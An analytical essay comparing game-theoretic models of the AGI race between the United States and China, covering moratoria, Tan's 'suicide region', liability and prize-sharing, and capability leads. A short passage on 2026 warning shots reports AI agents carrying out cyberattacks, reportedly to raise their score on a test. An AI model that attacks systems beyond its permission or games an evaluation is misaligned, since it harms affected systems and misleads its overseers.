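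With the winner's advantage written as V, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − V and a catastrophe −C. At equal pace, the front-runner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty, meaning how unsure the states are of what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead. With two equal states and σ at 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

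If V is 1, two equal states that both pause get 0.5 each. Racing against a pausing rival yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 if C is below 1.6. Against a racing rival, racing is better until C reaches 8.9. Above that, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, and safely. The two states therefore both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other.

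A smaller winner's advantage lowers both borders, to 0.8 and 5.9 when V is 0.7, because there is less to gain from winning. Greater technological uncertainty also favours pausing, because a given sprint raises the chance of winning by less. With V at 1 and σ at 0.2, the borders are 0.8 and 2.2.

A capability gap makes a fourth outcome possible, in which only the laggard races. A front-runner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal pace. It has no reason to race if the laggard pauses, and if C is above 1.4 it pauses even when the laggard races. Racing against a pausing front-runner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which is worthwhile until C reaches 3.6. Above 3.6 both pause, and they do not need to trust each other, because the front-runner would pause in any case. The formulas imply that the range of C in which trust matters disappears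 once the front-runner's chance of winning exceeds 79 per cent. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium easier to sustain, though this does not show that a country should race to gain a lead.

### Testing the 15 per cent and the two options

Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. These forecasts cover advanced AI as a whole, but the model requires an estimate of the extra danger of racing instead of pausing. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes the danger completely.

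The next table varies these assumptions for two equal states with V at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Assumption | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Racing carries a 15% risk, as in the paper | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk but is no faster than in the paper | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Racing carries a 15% risk, and pausing still carries 5% | 2.7 | 13.8 |

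In the model, doubling the danger of a race counterintuitively makes it much harder to justify pausing alone, because a single number represents both danger and speed. A state that accepts a 30 per cent risk also sprints twice as hard, and beats a pausing rival 95 per cent of the time. If the danger doubles but the speed does not, the upper border falls to 3.1. To apply the model, one would therefore need to know how much skipping safety work increases both a developer's speed and the risk.

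Limiting states to a full race or a full pause matters even more. Roussel and colleagues defend this limit as the way governments actually decide, and suggest that a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, would be rational only under very specific conditions. With C at 5, the original model has two stable outcomes, but if states can choose any risk from 0 to 15 per cent, with speed rising in proportion, only a pause by both is stable. If both states race, each gets −0.325. A state that stopped completely would get −0.431, so the race looks stable, but one that eased off to a 10 per cent risk would get −0.316. Its rival would then have a reason to ease off too, and this would continue until both paused.

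Small violations can also undermine a pause. With C at 2.5, a state that breaks a mutual pause with a full race gets 0.39 instead of 0.5, but one that cheats slightly, accepting a 5 per cent risk, gets 0.51. When equal states can choose any level of risk, both race fully if C is below 3.25 and both pause if it is above 4, and the wide range in which trust decides the outcome disappears. Roussel and colleagues attribute that range partly to their use of two discrete options. Whether a moratorium needs trust therefore depends partly on whether governments can choose intermediate levels of risk.

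They also argue that leaders increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatories that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of AI safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory, which is what C measures. People may also worry more because they think catastrophe is more likely, rather than worse. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an account of the argument from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, treats it as a separate question whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today.

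### Where advocates of racing and their critics part

Racing is the dominant strategy only if it beats mutual restraint when the rival holds back and beats surrender when the rival races. Most critics dispute the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this is a reason not to race. A state that threatened to gain such an advantage would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack first. It would also have to keep control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, and stop the few people in charge of that system from seizing power at home. If each danger had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the project, the project would survive all three only about half the time.

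*The Manhattan Trap* assigns each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, but the printed table yields them only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. With these values, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

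Katzke and Futerman's premises about states give less reason to expect cooperation than this table does. They assume security-minded states, for which being at a rival's mercy is no better than extinction. In the common notation, W is then 0 and L equals C. Any risk makes mutual restraint preferable to racing alone, but if the risk is 10 per cent, a state with an even chance of winning a race must be 82 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. At a risk of about one half, as in the example with three dangers, 34 per cent is enough. The case for easy cooperation therefore depends on the dangers being large, although Katzke and Futerman say that a mild preference for restraint would be enough.

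In one example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. Both outcomes count as equally bad, so the United States builds because losing control is less likely. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

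*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing and changes two of its payoffs. They say the ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| What the players do | Initial dilemma | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting the winner's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
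| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Some models assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because speed raises several independent risks, among them AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. An AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could widen the lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control.

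Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is strictly true, but with their final numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a player should race if it sees any chance that its rival will. The case for holding back therefore depends on their further argument that cooperation has other benefits. If mutual restraint were worth 4, a player should hold back once it was more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. Without the dangers they add to a mutual race, that threshold would be 67 per cent.

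They also argue that a country can influence what its rival does. Racing may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless, whereas diplomacy or deterrence might slow the rival down. Root (2026) models sabotage as a form of deterrence in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no AGI race was yet under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent between countries. The July 2026 letter from AI company staff suggests that companies, at least, have moved closer to one.

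Other critics raise the payoff for cooperating instead. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) grants that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes, but models developers as playing repeatedly and pooling what they learn, with the pool becoming more valuable as more of them contribute. If a developer gets 6 each period for cooperating, 8 for betraying the others once and 2 each period afterwards as punishment, cooperation lasts as long as developers value the next period at least a third as much as the current one. If pooling raises the 6 to 7, they need to value it only a sixth as much. Young's proof is a sketch, and its formula counts a harsher punishment as a higher payoff, so the exact conditions deserve little weight.

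Developers in Young's model advance faster when they share information, so cooperation in the model is not a form of restraint. The danger it models is rivals' growing strength, and its payoffs leave out the possibility of losing control of AGI. The result would therefore not reassure someone who fears AGI itself more than the fight over it.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), likewise base their stag hunt on what countries gain together from trade and from avoiding mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other. Their argument covers AI competition in general and may not apply to AGI if winning is worth far more than trade.

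In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the tables above, this holds only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint and each state is confident enough that the other will show restraint. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such checks could provide that confidence, but they would not be enough if the risk is below W/(W + C).

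The critics disagree about what a player should do when its rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on that case, which they consider unrealistic. In the LessWrong post's table and in the RAND model, the player should race too, however bad the catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it should pause if C is high enough.

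## Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), the first version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the case of a rival that will build AGI whatever others do. In the model, rational states deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by doing so, and a worse catastrophe would not make them wait.

Tan starts from the idea in finance that the opportunity to make an irreversible investment now or later is like a stock option. The right to wait is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, but competition encourages firms to invest sooner because a rival may take the prize first. Even so, the economist Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that all the firms may hold back if a race is uncertain enough. AGI is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan's explanation is that an ordinary firm that waits avoids the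 cost of its rival's failures, while a state that lets its rival deploy AGI first is ruined along with the rival if the system escapes control.

### Leading or following

Each of two players can deploy AGI at any moment, at a cost of I. V now stands for the total value of AGI, which changes randomly over time. Deployment is more likely to be safe the longer researchers have worked on safety, but each additional year helps less. If two years of work give a 50 per cent chance of safety, four years give 75 per cent and six years 88 per cent. With the remaining probability, q, deployment causes a catastrophe in which each player loses C.

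The first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. If the deployment is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest:

leader's payoff = (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qC − I

follower's payoff = (1 − q)SV − qC.

The expected loss from catastrophe, qC, is the same for both. It therefore drops out when a player compares the two roles, and leading is better if

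V > I / ((1 − q)(1 − 2S)).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. C is missing from the formula because the follower suffers the catastrophe too. If only the leader suffered it, a follower with no share of the prize would get 0, and leading would be better only if V exceeded (I + qC)/(1 − q). This threshold rises with C.

Tan derives that second formula for a nuclear first strike, where q is the chance that the enemy can retaliate. Under this formula, more destructive weapons give each side more reason to wait. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, says that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone in an AGI race, because all countries share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

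### The suicide region

A developer with no rival would compare deployment with doing nothing. It would expect to gain only if

V > (I + qC) / ((1 − q)(1 − S)).

Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of safety is 0.5, the follower gets nothing from a safe deployment, and a catastrophe causes each player a loss C of 10. A player then preempts its rival once the prize V passes 2, but deployment is worth its risk only when V is above 12. If C is 100, the first threshold stays at 2 and the second rises to 102. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the suicide region. When V is 6 and C is 10, leading yields 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and following yields −5, so each player would rather lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

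Two players may fail to wait even when both would gain by waiting. The usual argument for games of this kind works backwards. Suppose both plan to hold off until V reaches 12, where the leader breaks even. One of them will then go first, leaving the other with −5. A player that deploys at 11.9 instead expects to lose only 0.05 and avoids an even chance of losing 5. Its rival would therefore rather go at 11.8, and so on down to 2, where leading and following both yield −5. The argument depends on somebody deploying at 12, and a treaty that covered only the years in which everyone would expect to lose by deploying would not prevent that deployment.

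The revised paper adds a planner who maximises the two players' combined payoff and therefore counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player. The table shows the three thresholds when the investment is 1 and the follower gets nothing.

| Chance of catastrophe | C | A player preempts above | The leader expects to gain above | The planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 2.11 |
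| 20% | 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 45 | 85 |

Even a developer that deploys only when it expects to gain will deploy earlier than the planner would, because it ignores its rival's losses. The planner is also rather impatient, because it deploys as soon as the combined payoff is positive. At a V of 22 and a 50 per cent risk, that payoff is zero. If two more years of safety research halved the risk and V stayed the same, the payoff would be 16.5 − 5 − 1 = 10.5. A planner that allowed for learning would therefore often wait longer, so the race probably does more harm than the thresholds suggest.

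Tan places today's race inside the suicide region but does not estimate V or C. The first version of the paper cites estimates of the probability of catastrophe from 5 to about 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, with C at 10, the region is very narrow. Tan also cites estimates that AGI could be worth quadrillions of dollars. A larger prize makes it less likely that the race is in the region, because deployment may then be worth the risk even without a rival. The region is wide only if catastrophe is very bad compared with the prize, or fairly likely.

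If the investment is negligible and the follower gets nothing, the suicide region covers every risk above V/(V + C), where V is the gain from winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same cutoff. Above it, players in the post's model are in a stag hunt and could agree to pause, while players in Tan's model race.

### Making the leader pay or share

Since a larger catastrophe changes nothing, Tan looks for measures that affect the leader and the follower differently. One is private liability, which would require the leader to put up a deposit before deploying, either in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, which loses its capital when a specified event occurs. The leader would forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. A fine due only after an existential catastrophe would be useless because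 nobody would be left to collect it.

In Tan's equations, a deposit of K adds qK to the leader's expected costs and nothing to the follower's. If the follower gets nothing, a player preempts once V exceeds (I + qK)/(1 − q). This threshold matches the planner's when K is 2C, which Tan calls the double liability rule. The other measure is to raise S, the follower's share of the prize. The next table compares the two measures for an investment of 1, a 50 per cent risk and C at 10, where the planner deploys once V exceeds 22.

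| Measure | A player preempts above | The leader expects to gain above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 |
| Deposit of 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Deposit of 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Follower gets 20% | 3.3 | 15 |
| Follower gets 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Follower gets 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

With a deposit of 20, the leader delays deployment until the planner would approve of it, which closes the suicide region by the planner's measure. The region stays open by the leader's own measure because the leader still expects a loss. At a V of 22, its payoff is 11 − 15 − 1 = −5, the same as it would get as a follower.

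Tan's formula charges the leader the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, but as Tan describes it, a leader that deploys without a certificate would lose the deposit for certain. In that case, a deposit of 10 would raise the threshold to 22, half of what the double liability rule requires. The revised paper replaces an earlier formula, which implied that a winner-takes-all race needed no liability.

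Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more practical for accidents people would survive, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. A smaller deposit still raises the threshold, but a state that expects to lose its independence if it comes second may think even a large one is worth paying.

Sharing the prize deals with that fear directly. The share that brings the race into line with the planner is

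S = qC / (I + 2qC),

or 5/11 in the example, about 45 per cent. Leader and follower then both expect exactly 0 at a V of 22, so neither deploys at a loss. Smaller shares achieve surprisingly little. A 20 per cent share raises the preemption threshold only from 2 to 3.3 while raising the leader's break-even value from 12 to 15, so the suicide region actually gets wider. If C is 100, the required share is 49.5 per cent.

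If the follower gets half the prize, nobody wants to go first, since the follower receives as much as the leader without paying for the investment. Tan would still rather set the share too high than too low, because the harm from delay is limited and the harm from catastrophe may not be. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the lives lost each year would worry more about delay. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment to share the profits from AGI.

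Both measures require an authority that can make the leader pay, and no such authority exists for the United States and China. Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A broker would help laboratories share computing power, data and research results that do not directly threaten each other's business. It would charge them for the extra danger their faster progress causes (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the money on safety research. Laboratories would take part because finding partners and drawing up contracts on their own would cost more than the fee.

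The money speeds up safety research, which lowers q until the suicide region closes. With an investment of 1, a C of 10 and a follower's share of 10 per cent, q would have to fall to 1.25 per cent. If the follower gets nothing, the region never closes completely while any risk remains. When there is little other safety research, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 29 per cent. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the funded research speeds up AI capabilities as well, the scheme fails however many deals are made. The proposal therefore depends on telling safety research apart from capability research, and Kapelko admits that some overlap is unavoidable.

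### When one player's restraint lowers the risk

The cancellation depends on the follower facing the same risk as the leader. A small example, which does not come from Tan or the other papers, shows how much this matters. Let q₁ be the probability of catastrophe if one side races and q₂ the probability if both do. Suppose winning is worth as much as losing costs, so W equals L, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. The gains and losses from the contest then average out, and a player that races against a racing rival gets −q₂C. If it holds back instead, it gets −(1 − q₁)L − q₁C. Racing is better if

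(1 − q₁)L > (q₂ − q₁)C.

The left side is what a player loses on average by letting its rival win, and the right side is the extra danger the player adds by joining the race. Let L be 1, C be 10 and q₁ be 10 per cent.

| Risk if both race (q₂) | Payoff from racing | Payoff from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | −1.9 | Race |
| 15% | −1.5 | −1.9 | Race |
| 25% | −2.5 | −1.9 | Hold back |

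The choice changes when q₂ is 19 per cent. If q₁ and q₂ are equal, C drops out and the result is the same as Tan's. If they differ at all, a large enough catastrophe makes holding back the better choice. C has to exceed 18 if q₂ is 15 per cent, and 90 if q₂ is 11 per cent. The claim that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a player therefore holds only if the two risks are exactly equal. A weaker version is still true, because a player that can lower the risk only slightly will hold back alone only if it considers catastrophe far worse than defeat.

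The difference between the two risks probably depends on how close the race is. If two laboratories are level and each skips tests because of the other, one that stops also removes its rival's reason to hurry. A laboratory several years behind may change very little by stopping. The LessWrong post's author gave another reason for a difference in a comment under the post. The post's table assumes that only the first system matters, but a system built by the loser could also escape control. If that is likely enough, a player should pause even if its rival races.

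The risk can also depend on who leads. Tan considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, such a player preempts once V passes

(I − C(q_rival − q_own)) / (1 − q_own).

With an investment of 1, an own risk of 50 per cent and a rival's risk of 55 per cent, the threshold is 1 if C is 10, compared with 2 if the risks are equal. If C is 20, the threshold is 0 and the player deploys as soon as it can. When a player thinks its rival is riskier, a worse catastrophe therefore speeds up the race, and the people who worry most about it have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' work. If both sides in a race believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. A player that thinks its rival is safer has more reason to wait as C rises. If the rival's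 risk is 45 per cent, the threshold rises from 3 when C is 10 to 12 when C is 100.

### Whether it is too late for nobody to deploy

Tan's pessimism depends on two assumptions: that somebody will deploy AGI whatever a single player does, and that one player's restraint does not lower the total risk. The LessWrong post drops the first, so C counts in full for a player that trusts its rival to pause. Roussel and colleagues drop the second, because a state that pauses may still win safely. Abraham and colleagues keep the first, but in their model mutual restraint lowers the danger, so cooperation can be stable even if deployment is inevitable.

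Tan defends the first assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. The evidence includes a planned $100 billion supercomputer for OpenAI and Microsoft, China's state-backed data centres, American export controls on chips, and OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its team working on how to control superintelligence. Tan also expects voluntary pauses to fail because they do not change the payoffs.

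This evidence shows that companies and governments are investing heavily and may be neglecting safety, but not that either country would deploy a system it thought had an even chance of ruining everyone. A state can spend heavily on AGI and still decide not to deploy it. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons also makes different assumptions about the rival in each case. Tan assumes that peace continues if a state does not launch its nuclear weapons, but that the rival deploys AGI if the state does not. If Tan had assumed that the nuclear rival was about to strike anyway, the state would have had a reason to strike first in that case too.

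The second assumption is in some tension with the model itself, in which safety improves with time. A player that holds back achieves nothing if its rival deploys at the same moment anyway. But if its restraint leads the rival to deploy two years later, the risk in the earlier example falls from 50 to 25 per cent. A comparison at a single moment cannot show whether the rival would respond this way. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond, and find that a firm can pause on its own and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Trust also matters in another model with a shared disaster, summarised in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In that model, firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster, while firms with moderate trust may either race or stop at once.

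Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question another of the model's assumptions, that the winner would dominate the loser completely. This objection changes Tan's results less than one might expect, because most of the suicide region remains even if the follower's share is 20 or 30 per cent. Leaders' beliefs about that share may also matter more than its true size. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump on the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A president who believes this will behave as if the follower's share were zero. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks such rhetoric is dangerous and wants the two countries to cooperate against catastrophe.

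### Warning shots

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster, a kind of Chernobyl for AI, would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples of such a warning shot are a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen. Tan argues that such a disaster would not slow the race by itself. The players would learn that catastrophe is worse than they thought, but the harm from a catastrophe, C, cancels out of their decision whether to race. The race would even speed up if each player believed its own system was the safer one. Tan also cites the economists Growiec and Prettner, who found that people who recognise a larger threat of extinction become more impatient, which gives them less reason to prevent it.

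Tan's argument assumes that a warning shot changes players' estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident is at least as likely to change their estimates of how probable one is, and that probability, q, does not cancel out. If an accident raises the estimated risk from 50 to 80 per cent, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 5, because the leader is less likely to enjoy the prize. Players would then stop racing if AGI were worth 4, but not if it were worth 6. An accident could also show that two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, which would increase the difference between q₂ and q₁. Tan's claim is therefore too strong even within the model. The model does support the narrower claim that fear of a worse disaster is not enough to stop a player from racing if the rival is certain to deploy.

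In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a warning shot that raises the perceived harm of losing control can move states from a race to a moratorium. Their signs of rising concern also include a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and President Biden's order that October requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Neither led a major power to stop racing, so they are weak evidence about what a real accident would do.

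The events of 2026 are a slightly better test. Econlife's *When AI Meets the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reports that in April an unreleased Anthropic model worked out how to exploit security flaws in popular software. OpenAI's agents carried out their attacks in July, reportedly to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. The staff letter on pacing followed at the end of that month, and Amodei later cited the attacks as a reason for a slowdown. None of these incidents did catastrophic damage. People in the industry also had other reasons for concern, so it is hard to say how much the incidents contributed to the letter or to Amodei's position.

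The response fits Tan's model fairly well. Tan says a warning shot can work if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance through liability or prize-sharing. The staff letter and Amodei both asked governments for help, though the letter proposed neither liability nor prize-sharing.

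## Capability leads and hostility between rivals

In Tan's model, fear of catastrophe does not restrain anyone, because a player that gives way is in as much danger as before. Fear matters more if the player in second place can win only by being less careful than the leader, as in the first formal model of an AI race, presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. The paper began as an Oxford technical report and appeared in a journal in 2016.

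### How a lead buys safety

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility toward its rivals, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care which team wins safely, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

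Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so

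leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. The second team's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it overtakes or not, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team would overtake it with a safety just under 0.4. The leader would then cut its own safety a little to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety reached 0.25. With the same lead but hostility of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety of 0.5. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster.

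| Hostility | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving hostility. Someone who believes the formula can therefore recommend either racing now to build a lead and using it for safety later, or cooperating with the rival so that the rival has less to fear from losing. The choice depends on whether the lead or the hostility is easier to change, and on whether changing one also changes the other.

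Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the leads that could arise by chance. For two teams with μ at 1, the average probability of disaster is 59 per cent when hostility is 0.8 and 35 per cent when it is 0.4. Raising μ to 2 with hostility still at 0.8 also gives 35 per cent, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. They suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks adds little speed. They also find that teams usually take more risks when there are more teams or when they know more about each other's capabilities.

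In the notation of the earlier payoff tables, hostility is (W + L)/(W + C). If W and L are both 10 and C is 90, hostility is 0.2. If C rises to 190, hostility falls to 0.1 and the leader can maintain twice as much safety. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race safer in this model but has no effect in Tan's.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same hostility, but their derivation uses only the hostility of the team in second place. If the United States is ahead and China is second, American safety in the model depends on how much China fears an American victory, and American fear of China has no effect.

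### Racing first and slowing down later

The best-known case for a lead is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants an alliance of democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years over China. If the lead is only two months, he expects the United States to race through the development of superintelligence with no margin for safety. A larger lead would let it use some of the extra time for safety, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. Once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

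Racing ahead to gain time for safety work requires a real lead that lasts until the dangerous period, and a leader who then uses it for caution. Suppose the United States and China would both reach superintelligence in 36 months at their present pace. The United States sprints, is ready to take the last step after 24 months, and uses the remaining 12 for safety work. Superintelligence still arrives after 36 months, but a year of work has moved to the end, when researchers can study much stronger systems. If the sprint leads China to hurry and be ready after 28 months, the United States has only four months for that late work, and the total time falls to 28 months. Racing for a lead therefore makes sense if late safety work is much more valuable than early work and the rival does not speed up much in response.

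Aschenbrenner worries most about keeping the lead. He expected American algorithms to become worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power, but thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal them. China could also steal a finished model, and it builds power stations much faster than the United States does. He proposes locking down the laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this can happen quickly. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, while stopping the best-resourced state attackers requires level five. They add that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it, since followers can learn from the leader's models.

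The third condition conflicts with the reason for wanting a lead. Aschenbrenner argues that being one to three years ahead on superintelligence could bring a military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. But a country that spends 18 months of a two-year lead on safety has only six months of lead left with which to dominate its rivals. He thinks a few months could be enough if AI improves itself very fast. But then spending even a short part of the lead on safety would put victory at risk, and a government that cared about winning would be reluctant to do it. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that a narrow victory is worth as much as a wide one, so the leader in their model has no use for its lead except safety.

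### How large the American lead is

Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, though its figure continues the earlier trend.

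By late November the outlook had changed, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by as much as nine months. The reasons included US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A 3 per cent gap in test scores is consistent with a nine-month lag, because even a small difference in scores may take a long time to close. Public tests also exclude anything the laboratories have not released.

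Using any of these figures in the formula requires knowing how long full precautions would take. With a lead of 0.2, the leader could spend a fifth of that time on safety and still finish level with a rival that takes no precautions. The next table converts leads in months into the leader's safety, assuming that full precautions take either 12 or 48 months. The longer figure is close to the delay that a single developer would choose in Gan's scenario.

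| Lead | 12 months of precautions, hostility 0.8 | 48 months, hostility 0.8 | 48 months, hostility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21% | 5% | 10% |
| 9 months | 94% | 23% | 47% |
| 24 months | 100% | 63% | 100% |

A nine-month lead is nearly enough if full precautions take a year, but far from enough if they take four. Even Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would leave a 37 per cent chance of disaster against a very hostile rival. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, so we could not tell whether a lead is sufficient even with a more exact estimate of its length.

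tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters for pacing is what the lead would become if American companies slowed down. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If Chinese developers would advance at half their usual speed without new American models to learn from, a nine-month gap would take 18 months to close, compared with nine months if they depended on nobody. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation especially important because its influence may be large and companies can act to limit it.

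How much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' progress is in dispute. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this is not the only explanation. Chinese laboratories have less computing power and have learned to use it more efficiently. The progress they make through efficiency would probably continue if American companies paused.

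### When a race for a lead provokes the rival

Critics of racing object that trying to widen the lead also makes the rival more afraid. In the formula, racing improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than hostility. If racing raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubles hostility from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The same objection applies to export controls and the crackdown on distillation, though they widen the lead without making American companies go faster.

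Whether racing would provoke China depends on what China would do otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its investment showed that it was racing for AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid starting a race it might lose.

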